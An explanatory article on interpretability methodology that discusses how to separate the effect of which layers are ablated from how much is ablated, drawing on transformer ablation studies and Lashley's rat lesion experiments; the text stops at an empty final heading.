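# Separating location effects from dose effects in layer ablation experiments

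## What would show that an effect comes from which layers were removed?

In layer ablation, researchers disable one or more layers of a trained neural network and measure how much worse it performs. If a language model can no longer do arithmetic without layers 14 to 18, that suggests, but does not prove, that arithmetic happens in those layers. Neurologists make a similar inference when they judge what a brain region does from what a patient loses after an injury.

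A conclusion of this kind is a localization claim, meaning a claim that a function depends on particular layers more than on others. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call localization a basic goal of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer how networks compute. Because the claim is a comparison, one damaging ablation cannot support it alone. It also requires a second ablation, elsewhere in the network, that does less harm. Many of the problems in these experiments come from the choice of that second ablation.

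### Layers and the residual stream

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in sequence. Each layer usually has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward part (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Some authors count each part as a layer, so eight layers in one paper can equal four in another.

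The standard picture of this process comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They call the running vector for each token the residual stream. A layer takes the stream as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the token's vector when it reaches layer l, and f is that layer's computation. Each layer only adds its output to this vector, so at any point the vector equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

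Skipping a layer sets its output to zero, which leaves h(l+1) = h(l), so the next layer receives the skipped layer's input unchanged. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, disable layers this way, and *TELL-TALE* (2025), a paper on shrinking models for particular tasks, treats removing a layer as the same operation. The experiment is possible only because each layer's output is added to its input. In a plain stack, where each layer passes on only its own output, zeroing one layer would cut off the signal.

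Skipping a layer removes its output and also changes the input to every later layer, so those layers compute something different. In a network of 32 layers, skipping layer 2 changes the input of 30 later layers, while skipping layer 30 changes the input of two. A layer's position can therefore affect how much damage skipping it causes, regardless of what the layer does.

### Ablation and patching

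Ablation means removing a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, which for a whole layer is the same as skipping it. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference inputs, which preserves whatever the component adds regardless of the input. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another, randomly drawn input, and researchers then average the damage over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that resample ablation is quite different from mean ablation, because it averages the effects of many real activations instead of inserting one average activation.

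Perturbation size is the distance an ablation moves the residual stream, measured as a vector length, and it depends on the ablation method. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. The vector (3, 1) arrives at a layer, which adds (0.5, −1) and passes (3.5, 0) to the next layer. Zero ablation leaves (3, 1), which is 1.12 away from (3.5, 0). If the layer's average output is (0.4, −0.6), mean ablation gives (3.4, 0.4), which is only 0.41 away.

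The replacement value can also cause damage itself. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information the component carried about the input, from spoofing, where the inserted value gives later layers false information or pushes them into states that never occurred in training. They searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on completing a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They attribute all of the excess damage from those two methods to spoofing. An experimenter who compares two sets of layers should at least ablate both by the same method.

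It also helps to check that the experiment removed the intended component. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and a final projection mixes their outputs. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited existing code that zeroed a slice of the output after this mixing, and so removed a little of many heads instead of all of one. None of the five heads that looked most important under the faulty code were among the top five under the corrected code.

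Patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. In Zhang and Nanda's example, the researcher stores the model's activations as it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then runs the model twice on "The Colosseum is in", first unchanged and then with one component's activation overwritten by the stored one. If the overwritten run answers "Paris", that component probably matters for producing the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction denoising and say that it tests whether an activation is enough to restore a behaviour. Copying the other way, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, tests whether the model needs the original activation, and they call this noising. Resample ablation is a form of noising.

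### The confound

A localization claim rests on comparing the damage from removing target layers, where the function supposedly sits, with the damage from removing control layers. If the two sets differ in size, we can't attribute the difference in damage to location, because removing more layers usually does more harm wherever they are.

An effect may come from the location of the intervention or from its dose. Location is which layers the experimenter intervenes on. It includes their depth, meaning how far through the network they lie (often given as a fraction from 0 to 1), and their individual identity at a given depth. Dose is how much the experimenter intervenes on. Unless qualified, it means the number of layers, but perturbation size is a second measure of it. Two sets of layers can differ in any of these four ways.

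Number is the easiest difference to spot, and architecture sometimes forces it on the experimenter. Borobia and colleagues studied a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, in which 18 of the 24 layers use linear attention, a cheaper substitute for ordinary attention, and 6 use the ordinary kind. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stood at 7.6 for the intact model. It rose to 625 without the 6 ordinary layers and to 268,337 without the 18 linear ones. Taken alone, these figures cannot show that the linear kind matters more for prediction, because the experimenters took out three times as many of them. (Borobia and colleagues accordingly also removed equal numbers of randomly chosen layers.)

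Removing the same number of components does not guarantee perturbations of equal size. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in the language model Mistral, whose average accuracy over several tasks was 0.703. Accuracy fell to 0.697 without eight of its attention parts and to 0.534 without eight of its MLPs. The number of parts removed cannot explain that gap, but the MLPs may have been adding longer vectors to the residual stream, so that removing them took more away. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) addresses this problem for much smaller components by using control sets whose joint contribution to the residual stream has about the same length as that of the targets.

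Depth is harder to keep constant because networks are not uniform from bottom to top. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, bypassed one layer at a time and recorded the rise in loss, the model's prediction error. In the transformers they tested, bypassing layers near the input raised the loss most, and the first layer often had by far the largest effect. Any set of early layers is therefore likely to look important compared with a set of late ones. In some designs, a component's type is also tied to its depth. The image network MambaVision combines attention with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence step by step, and within each stage it places every Mamba block before every attention block. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, point out that a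 difference between the two types there could equally be due to position.

Once two sets of components match in number, perturbation size and depth, only the identity of the components can explain a difference in effect. Experiments on attention heads can get close to this because every layer has many heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a design in which, for each layer where the researchers ablated some number of heads of interest, they ablated the same number of other heads from that layer as a control. Experiments on whole layers can't do this because there is only one layer at each depth, so a depth-matched control has to use neighbouring layers. Such a control can still change a conclusion. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found that layers chosen as the best place to read a concept beat the same number of control layers at matched depth in 263 of 493 cases, which is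 no better than chance.

How much an experimenter must control depends on the claim. "Early layers matter more than late ones" is a claim about depth, so it would be a mistake to test it by comparing only layers at matched depths. "Layers 14 to 18 carry out reasoning" is about those five layers in particular, and it fails if removing any five layers from that part of the network would do as much damage.

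### An invented example

A hypothetical 32-layer network scores 80% on a reasoning test. Removing any one layer lowers the score by 4 points, and these losses add up, so the score depends only on how many layers are removed.

Removing more layers from one location than from another can make a dose effect look like a location effect. Suppose a research team suspects that layers 14 to 18 are "reasoning layers". They remove all five, and the score falls by 20 points, to 60%. They then remove one control layer, layer 22, and the score falls by 4 points, to 76%. Because removing the target layers did five times the damage, the team reports that it has found where reasoning happens. But removing five control layers, such as layers 20 to 24, would also have lowered the score to 60%, so the whole difference came from the number of layers removed.

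Suppose instead that removing layer 16 lowers the score by 16 points, while removing any other layer still lowers it by 4. Removing layers 14 to 18 then lowers the score by 32 points, and removing layers 20 to 24 still lowers it by 20. Both sets contain five layers, so the 12-point gap is a location effect that remains under a count-matched control.

| Invented network | Layers 14–18 removed | One control layer removed | Five control layers removed |
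|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer costs 4 points | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Layer 16 costs 16 points, the rest 4 | 32 | 4 | 20 |

If the team had used a single control layer, it would have found a 28-point gap in the changed network. Location accounts for 12 points, and the four extra layers account for the other 16. So the unequal comparison can exaggerate a real effect as easily as it can create a false one. It can also hide a real effect. Removing layer 16 alone causes a 16-point drop, the same as removing any four ordinary layers, so a team that compared those two ablations would conclude that layer 16 is ordinary.

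Dividing the damage by the number of layers removed would have revealed the first mistake, because the result is 4 points per layer on both sides. This correction works here only because the damage from each layer adds up in the invented example, which it often doesn't in real networks.

A third version shows why removing equal numbers of layers may still not be enough. In it, removing each of the first eight layers lowers the score by 8 points, and removing each later layer lowers it by 4. Removing layers 3 to 7 therefore lowers the score by 40 points, while removing five layers from the second half lowers it by 20. This difference is a real effect of location, but removing any five of the first eight layers would also have lowered the score by 40 points, so the result gives no reason to single out layers 3 to 7.

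In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built about 53,000 cut-down versions of four language models by removing layers in pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, 3 of the 16 pairs were critical, meaning that removing any one of them alone more than doubled the model's perplexity. Each of these single-pair removals took out two layers, so the number of layers removed cannot explain why some pairs mattered more. Across the four models, the critical pairs were usually the first ones. This makes depth a strong candidate explanation, but it remains unclear how much of the effect is due to the particular layers.

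### Why the distinction matters

Engineers prune models by removing whole layers to make them faster and cheaper to run. They commonly rank the layers by a score and remove the lowest. Tropeano and colleagues, for example, score each layer by how much it changes its input and remove those that change it least. Kousar and Zia warn that a score which reflects position instead of content can lead engineers to remove the wrong parts. This is less of a concern if the engineer measures the damage from the exact removal planned, because that damage matters whatever its cause. A pruning budget also fixes the number of layers to remove. The confound returns when someone uses pruning results to infer what a kind of layer does and the removed sets differed in size or depth.

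Model editing relies on localization more directly. In locate-then-edit, researchers use patching to find where a model recalls a fact, then rewrite the weights there, for example to change Lionel Messi's club from Barcelona to Inter Miami. *Moir* (2026) follows this practice, choosing for each model the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total patching effect. However, Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the layers where edits worked best only partly overlapped with those picked out by patching, and they chose their editing layers by testing edits directly. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the researchers found the right place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case in which editing a single attention head made a model as truthful as retraining the whole model did, although no one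 place in the network was responsible for truthfulness.

Claims about how models work depend most on correct localization, because work that produces a faster model or corrects a fact can still be useful if the localization is wrong. Huang concludes that an ablation result is "not self-certifying". In GPT-2 small, Huang selected five heads for their effect on a copying task. Ablating them damaged that task far more than ablating other heads from the same layers, which is good evidence that the choice of heads mattered. But a larger rerun found no convincing sign that those heads served copying in particular.

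## How did brain research deal with the size and place of a lesion?

Studies of brain lesions, or areas of damaged tissue, face the same confound because lesions differ in both size and place, and large ones tend to do more harm than small ones. The American psychologist Karl Lashley tried to separate the effects of size and place in experiments on rats, which he published in 1929 as *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*.

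### Lashley's rats

Lashley had already looked for where learned habits are located in the brain with Shepherd Ivory Franz, who operated on the rats that Lashley trained. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, they reported little evidence of localization in two 1917 papers. For the larger study of 1929, Lashley destroyed different amounts of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, in different places and counted the errors the rats made in mazes with one, three or eight blind alleys. Some rats learned a maze after surgery, while others learned it beforehand and were retested afterward.

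In Lashley and Wiley's *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, rats with larger lesions made more errors, especially in the harder mazes. The correlation between lesion size and learning errors was 0.86 for the maze with eight blind alleys, 0.65 for the one with three and 0.30 for the one with one. The lesion's location seemed to matter little. When Lashley compared rats with damage in different areas, the groups deviated from equality by an average of only 13%.

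This work produced two principles. Mass action, which concerns dose, holds that performance depends on how much tissue remains. Equipotentiality, which concerns location, holds that any part of a functional area can perform the function of any other part. The invented network in which each layer removed lowers the score by 4 points fits both principles.

Lashley thought that the importance of a lesion's location depended on the task. *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (Lashley, 1930) reports that rats lost the habit of choosing between a bright and a dark path only after damage to the visual area. Destroying that area also abolished the maze habit, but so did destroying any other area of equal size.

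The 1929 evidence on place was also limited. Lashley and Wiley concede that it came from few animals and that the areas compared overlapped, which may have evened out the averages. They ran a new series with 127 operated rats and four mazes that differed only in their number of blind alleys. The correlation between lesion size and errors averaged 0.72, which confirmed the effect of size but left much of the variation in errors unexplained. For example, two rats that had each lost 29.4% of the cortex made 501 and 7,163 errors in the same maze, excluding the first trial.

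Much of this leftover variation was stable. Nearly all the operated rats also learned a fifth maze, and their errors in it had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.92 with their errors in the earlier one. If lesion size had been the only link between the two scores, the correlation should have been about 0.72 × 0.72, or 0.52. Ordinary differences between rats are an unlikely explanation, because the two scores correlated only weakly in most groups of unoperated animals. The location of the damage could explain the extra correlation, but so could injuries beneath the cortex or errors in measuring the lesions.

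### Hunter's objection

Walter Hunter, another American psychologist, objected in 1930 that maze running was the wrong test. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. If each sense has its own area of cortex, a larger lesion damages more of these areas and removes more of the rat's cues. Errors then rise with lesion size even though every function has a fixed place.

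Suppose that four senses each occupy a different quarter of a rat's cortex, and that losing any one of them adds 10 errors. A lesion covering any two quarters then adds 20. The number of errors depends only on the lesion's size, as mass action and equipotentiality require, even though each sense is confined to one quarter. A test of smell alone would show that smell has its own place, because only one of the four quarter-sized lesions would affect the score.

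A size effect therefore can't refute localization. We should expect one whenever a test draws on several localized functions and adds up the losses. Many measures of language models work this way. Perplexity, for example, rises whether a model has lost its grammar or its knowledge of facts.

Lashley had evidence against the simplest version of Hunter's account. He reported that blinding a trained rat did not affect its maze habit, whereas destroying the visual area abolished the habit even in rats that had been blind when they learned it. So the visual area must have contributed something besides sight. But the maze errors alone could not show whether that contribution was specific to the visual area.

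### Correcting for lesion volume

Neurologists can't choose where their patients' lesions fall, so they correct for size statistically. In lesion-symptom mapping, researchers scan the brains of many patients, often after strokes, and divide the images into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they compare the test scores of patients with damage there to those of patients without it. Without a correction for size, a voxel that only large lesions reach will look important, because patients with damage there have also lost a lot of tissue elsewhere.

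A common remedy is to add total lesion volume to the regression:

score = a + b·D + c·V + error

D is the damage at the voxel and V is the patient's total lesion volume. The coefficient b estimates how strongly damage at that voxel affects the score among patients with equally large lesions. A cruder method first subtracts the part of each score that volume predicts, then relates the remainder to D.

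Both methods can hide a true effect when lesion volume and place are correlated. Strokes follow the arteries, so some regions are damaged mainly in large strokes. Suppose only one region matters for a task, and damage to it has a correlation of 0.9 with total volume. Volume will then predict the scores well, although it has no effect of its own. The subtraction method attributes most of the region's effect to volume and leaves 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of it. The regression's estimates are right on average but vary widely. Researchers would need about five times as many patients (1/0.19) to get the same precision as if volume and place were uncorrelated.

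Layer ablation has an advantage here because the experimenter chooses what to remove. Removing one, three and five layers at each of several depths makes the number of layers removed uncorrelated with their depth. But if every target ablation removes five layers and every control removes one, number and depth are perfectly correlated, and no statistical correction can separate their effects afterwards.

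### Single and double dissociation

Researchers can also deal with lesion size by adding a second task. If a lesion impairs performance on one task but not the other, neurologists call the result a single dissociation. The impaired task may simply be easier to disrupt, so a single dissociation doesn't show that the damaged area serves that task in particular.

Lashley's maze experiments show how this can happen. Lesions of more than 15% of the cortex, wherever they were, seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while lesions of up to 50% did not affect the habit of running a simpler one. A 30% lesion anywhere in the cortex would therefore dissociate the two habits. Lashley also describes monkeys, studied by his colleague Jacobsen, that had learned to open several simple puzzle boxes and one box that combined their latches. After losing their frontal or parietal lobes, they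 could still open the simple boxes but not the combined one.

In a double dissociation, damage to area A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to area B does the reverse. Dose alone can't produce this pattern, provided that extra damage never helps, because the larger dose would do at least as much harm on both tasks. Researchers have applied the same logic to knowledge and reasoning in language models.

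However, ruling out dose does not prove that a system has separate modules. David Plaut and Tim Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to an artificial network can produce crossed deficits without separate modules (cited in Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*).

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) came close to showing a double dissociation in language models in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They looked for parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that mattered across several languages, and others that mattered mainly for English, Chinese or French. In each case they set the top 1% to zero. They then used the models' internal activations to predict brain scans of people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the shared parameters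 reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%. Removing the parameters for one language mainly weakened the predictions for native speakers of that language.

The lesions involved comparable numbers of parameters, and Cui and colleagues spread the shared lesion evenly over all layers, so neither the number of parameters nor their depth is an obvious explanation. The size of the perturbation could still have differed between the shared lesion and the others. This is less likely to explain the contrast between languages, because a lesion that was only stronger should have weakened the predictions for all three groups of listeners.

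### Recovering a lesion from its symptoms

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, asked whether a damaged model's errors reveal the location and strength of the damage. They used LLaVA-Vicuna 13B, a model that answers questions about images and has 40 layers in its language part. Each lesion affected a single layer, so dose varied only in the share of that layer's units whose weights received random noise and in the strength of the noise. They tested 11 shares, from 0 to 100%, and 11 noise strengths in each layer, for a total of 4,840 settings.

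At every setting, the model named 175 drawings from a test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. A classifier sorted the answers into seven types, such as correct answers, invented words and words related in meaning to the right one. Yang and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network to predict the settings from the answers, and tested it on settings not used in its training.

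It predicted the share of units best, accounting for 57% of the variation, compared with 32% for noise strength. It identified the exact layer in 14.8% of cases and came within five layers in 77.6%, compared with 2.5% and 27.5% for guessing. The answers therefore contained enough information to locate the layer approximately, but usually not exactly.

Even that depended on details that the seven error types leave out. The network's input had 166 features, including the wording of the answers and the model's confidence in them. When Yang and colleagues supplied only the rates of the seven types, the network identified the exact layer in 4.9% of cases and came within five layers in 35%. It still predicted the share of units almost as accurately as with all the features. A coarse test can thus preserve most of the information about dose while losing most of it about location, as Lashley's mazes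 may have done.

Applying the recovered settings to an undamaged copy of the model closely reproduced the original mix of errors in 81.4% of cases. The success rate did not detectably depend on whether the network had identified the exact layer.

To find out which settings mattered, Yang and colleagues repeated the test with some of the predicted settings replaced. With all the predicted settings, the success rate was 79.9% this time. It fell to 62.8% when they used a random layer, and to 42.4% when they kept the predicted layer but used the average share and noise strength. They conclude that the behaviour depends mainly on how strongly the lesion disrupts the model, and less on its location. They suggest that many layers are functionally redundant, but accept that their features may have been too poor to tell the layers apart.

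There are reasons to read that conclusion narrowly. In 440 of the 4,840 settings, the share of units damaged was zero, so the layer could not matter, but replacing no damage with average damage was bound to spoil the match. The loss from averaging was greatest for the weakest lesions, so a study that left out very weak lesions would probably have found a smaller advantage for dose. The success criterion also used only the seven error types, which carry little information about location. Even so, randomizing the layer caused a drop of 17 points, which is a substantial location effect, and similarity fell most for lesions in the first ten layers.

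### Random lesions of the same size

Roll and colleagues damaged five language models of about a billion parameters each by setting between 25% and 100% of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. Another language model then checked the damaged models' writing for symptoms of aphasia. In one of the five, Gemma-3-1B, they also controlled for dose by comparing lesions of a chosen component throughout the first 13 layers with lesions that zeroed the same number of weights at random.

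Whether the choice of weights appeared to matter depended on the measure. The intact model's responses had an average length of 27.4. Zeroing the part of attention that computes "keys", which help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, reduced this to 2.9, while random lesions of the same size (3.8 million weights) left it at 27.3. For an MLP component with 103.5 million weights, the targeted lesion cut the length to 1.0, while random lesions raised it to 36.3. But at least one symptom appeared in 80% of responses after the targeted attention lesion and in 83% after the random ones. For the MLP component, the figures were 90% and 97%. The overall symptom rate alone would have suggested that the choice of weights made no difference.

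Roll and colleagues acknowledge that the random lesions matched the number of weights but not the disturbance inside the model. In two models, they therefore paired MLP lesions with attention lesions in the same layer that changed the next-token predictions and the final internal state by similar amounts. The symptom profiles of the paired lesions still differed, with a median distance of 27 percentage points across all symptoms combined.

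That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much the profiles of two lesions to the same component would differ. In a smaller check on Gemma, the researchers zeroed 75% of the same component's weights with different random draws, and the profiles differed by 13.5 points on average, compared with 17.3 points between attention and MLP components. Much of the distance between two profiles can therefore come from which weights the lesion happens to hit.

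Lesions in early layers did the most harm, and those beyond about 70% of the way through the model had almost no effect. Symptoms such as missing function words peaked in the first layers, while malformed words peaked about 60% of the way through. Roll and colleagues rescaled each symptom to its own maximum, which hides how rare some symptoms were. Sound-related symptoms, which include malformed words, had an average rate of only 0.2% across the damaged models' outputs, so their peak, and with it the apparent double dissociation between depths, may rest on few cases.

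In a model with seven billion parameters, damage to any single layer produced no detectable symptoms. When Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once, zeroing 25% of the weights in one MLP component raised the rate of repetitive loops to 41%.

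## Why is the damage from several layers not the sum of single removals?

Damaging several layers at once made repetitive loops common in Roll and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model, although adding up the single-layer results would have predicted no symptoms. This is a problem for the most obvious correction for dose, dividing the damage by the number of layers removed.

### Interactions between layers

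Let S be the set of layers removed and D(S) the resulting damage, measured as the fall in a score or the rise in a loss. D(a) is the damage from removing layer a alone, and D(a,b) is the damage from removing layers a and b together. The interaction of two layers is the part of their joint damage that the single removals don't account for:

I(a,b) = D(a,b) − D(a) − D(b)

A positive interaction means removing two layers together does more damage than the two single removals added together, and a negative one means it does less. For larger sets, D(S) equals the sum of the single damages, plus all the pairwise interactions, plus terms for triples and larger groups.

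If every interaction were zero, D(S) divided by the number of layers would be the average damage from removing one layer alone, and a researcher could fairly compare five target layers with one control layer. Otherwise the comparison fails even when all layers are alike. Suppose that removing any layer alone does 4 points of damage and that each pair has an interaction of 1 point. Five layers contain ten pairs, so removing them does 5 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 30 points of damage. That is 6 points per layer, compared with 4 for the control, so the target layers look 50% more important than an identical control layer. With an interaction of −1 point per pair, the damage would be 10 points, or 2 per layer, and the target layers would look half as important as the control.

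In real models the interactions are large. Su and colleagues compared the rise in loss from removing several pairs of layers with the sum of the rises from removing each pair alone. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average discrepancy was 21% of the damage when they removed two pairs and 50% when they removed six. In Llama-3.1-8B, it grew from 7% to 25%. Kousar and Zia found even stronger compounding in the image network MambaVision, by a factor of 3.7 to 8.4.

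The direction of the interaction varied within each model. The few critical pairs, which more than double perplexity when removed alone, interacted negatively with each other, because once one removal has broken the model, another can do little further damage. The other layers interacted positively. The effect was strongest between neighbours and close to zero for layers more than about ten apart.

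Removing a block of neighbouring layers tends to do more damage than removing the same number of scattered layers. When Su and colleagues removed four or more pairs, the least harmful choice always consisted of two or three separate runs of layers. Removing the least harmful single block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than that choice.

Measuring every pair would not solve the problem, because pairwise interactions explained only 52% to 76% of the discrepancy when three of the two-layer groups were removed. The higher-order terms grew as more groups were removed. When Su and colleagues used only single and pairwise terms to predict the best layers to remove, the predicted choice was 189 to 226,000 times worse than the true best one.

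### Paths through a residual network

One reason to expect interactions between removals is that residual networks contain many overlapping paths. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, pointed out that information can either pass through a block's computation or skip it. Two blocks therefore allow four paths: through both, only the first, only the second, or neither. A network with n blocks has 2^n paths.

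Removing one block destroys every path that runs through it, which is half of all paths. Removing two blocks destroys three quarters of the paths rather than all of them, because a quarter run through both blocks and would be counted twice if the single losses were added. In general, removing k of n blocks leaves 2^(n−k) of the 2^n paths, so removing 6 blocks of 24 leaves 2^18 out of 2^24, or one path in 64.

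Veit and colleagues tested how much these losses matter in networks that classify small images. Deleting any one layer of VGG, a plain network without skip connections, reduced its performance to chance. They then deleted single blocks from a 54-block residual network. This had a noticeable effect only when the deleted block was one that shrinks the image, and even then the effect was modest.

The error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks at random. With ten blocks gone, it was still around 0.2, although only 2^44 of the 2^54 paths remained, or one in 1,024 (the paper says roughly one in a million, which is a mistake). If damage were proportional to the share of paths lost, the first deletion would have done half of all possible damage.

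Veit and colleagues explain this by comparing the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, in which each extra member adds less than the one before. They also found that short paths carried almost all of the training signal. Short paths are much more likely to survive random deletions. A path through 5 of the 54 blocks has about a one in three chance of surviving the loss of ten random blocks, compared with about one in 2,800 for a path through 27 blocks. If the trained network's output also depends mostly on short paths, the network could lose nearly all its paths and still perform well.

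Path counting explains why layers can interact, but it doesn't provide a usable measure of dose because the count depends on what we call a block. If each transformer layer is one block, skipping six layers leaves one path in 64. If we treat the attention part and the MLP of each layer as separate blocks, the same ablation removes 12 blocks and leaves one path in 4,096.

### Self-repair

In a language model, later components can also partly compensate for an ablation by changing what they contribute. This effect, called self-repair, can make a layer look less important than it is when it is the only one removed.

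*The Hydra Effect* measured self-repair in a 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, the researchers ablated the attention part or the MLP of one layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts in turn.

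They measured two effects on the logit of the model's preferred next token (the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities). The direct effect is what the ablated part had been adding to that logit. The total effect is how far the logit fell once later layers had reacted. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be larger because an ablation also deprives later layers of an input.

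Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. Later attention layers often contributed more than before. For instance, attention in layer 20 increased its contribution after attention in layer 18 was ablated. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the general cause of self-repair.

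Suppose layer a adds 10 points to a logit, and layer b, which is normally inactive, supplies 7 points whenever a is missing. Then D(a) is 3 and D(b) is 0, but D(a,b) is 10, which gives an interaction of +7. Single removals would make a look minor and b irrelevant. *The Hydra Effect* didn't test joint removals but called for studies that ablate several parts at once.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case for attention heads. GPT-2 small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three main heads contribute much of the answer, and eight others act as backups. The intact model favours the right name over the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Removing the three main heads lowered this margin by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well brought the total damage to 1.9 times the sum of the single removals.

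Gong and colleagues also checked whether any equally strong ablation would have brought out these backups. They ranked the remaining heads by how much more important each became after they removed the three main heads. A true backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. They then removed other sets of three heads that matched the original three in damage, size of the change to the output, and depth. The figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. So the backups depended on which heads were missing, and the strength of the ablation could not explain them.

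Some self-repair has a fixed limit. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the same naming task in Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but were trained on the same data. In these models, certain heads lower the logit of the right name, and they lower it less when the heads that retrieve the name are missing. This compensation can grow only until their effect reaches zero. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads one after another from the 410-million-parameter model, the effect was almost zero by the tenth removal.

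The amount of repair also depended on the model's size. Gupta and colleagues compared ablations that each removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the whole loss and ended slightly above its original margin, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. A correction for self-repair derived from a small model could therefore be badly wrong for a large one. Whether all of this recovery is repair is disputed, since *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes at least some of it to fixed counterweights.

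For whole layers, the link between self-repair and positive interactions is weaker than these results suggest. Su and colleagues measured how much of a removed contribution later layers restored, and this barely predicted how strongly two groups of layers interacted (a rank correlation of 0.17). The distance between the groups predicted it much better (0.72). The interactions between neighbours remained when they replaced the missing groups with their average contributions, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs to the later layers weren't the cause.

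The only explanation with some support was that nearby layers compute similar things, and the evidence for it was clear in just two of the four models. If it is right, either of two similar layers can compensate for the loss of the other, and the full damage appears only when both are removed.

### Floors and overlapping damage

Joint damage can also be smaller than the sum. This can happen when a score is already close to its floor, the lowest value possible on the test, or when two ablations cause errors on the same questions.

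In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) edited layers instead of skipping them. They deleted the 1% of directions along which selected weight matrices amplify their input most. They edited layers 16 to 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then all together, and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, starting with the most damaging single edit.

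| Layer edited | 20 | 22 | 18 | 24 | 16 | 21 | 19 | 23 | 17 | Sum | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 21.2 | 18.9 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 99.5 | 34.3 |

The drops from the single edits add up to 99.5 points, but the joint edit lowered accuracy by only 34.3 points, from 57.8% to 23.5%. Chance accuracy is close to zero because the model has to write out each answer instead of choosing from a list, so accuracy could fall by at most about 57.8 points. This limit can account for 41.7 points (99.5 − 57.8) of the 65.2-point shortfall. The other 23.5 points need a different explanation, because the jointly edited model still solved 23.5% of the problems and could have fallen further.

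Overlap is a plausible explanation for the rest. If each edit made the model fail a random share of the problems it could still solve, the losses would compound rather than add, and about 8% of the problems would remain solved. If the weaker edits affected only problems that the model already failed after the edit to layer 20, 36.6% would remain. The observed 23.5% lies between these two figures, which suggests that the edits often broke the same answers. Some easy problems may also survive any edit of this kind, in which case the lowest accuracy such edits can produce would be above zero. The accuracy figures alone can't separate these two explanations.

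A second comparison from the same experiments avoids the floor at zero accuracy. Editing the weights that determine which tokens attention draws from lowered GSM8K accuracy by 25.1 points, and editing those that determine what information it passes on lowered accuracy by 14.7. If the damage had added up, editing both sets would have lowered accuracy by 39.8 points, to 18%, still well above zero. Accuracy fell by 29.6 points, so the interaction was −10.2 points.

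Shihab and colleagues suggest redundancy, a shared bottleneck or the limited range of the score as possible reasons for the shortfall. With a bottleneck, several steps would all have to succeed, so once one had failed, breaking another would do no further damage. They also mention that later layers can compensate for a single edit, but this would reduce the shortfall, because it makes the single drops and therefore their sum smaller.

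### Adding one more ablation

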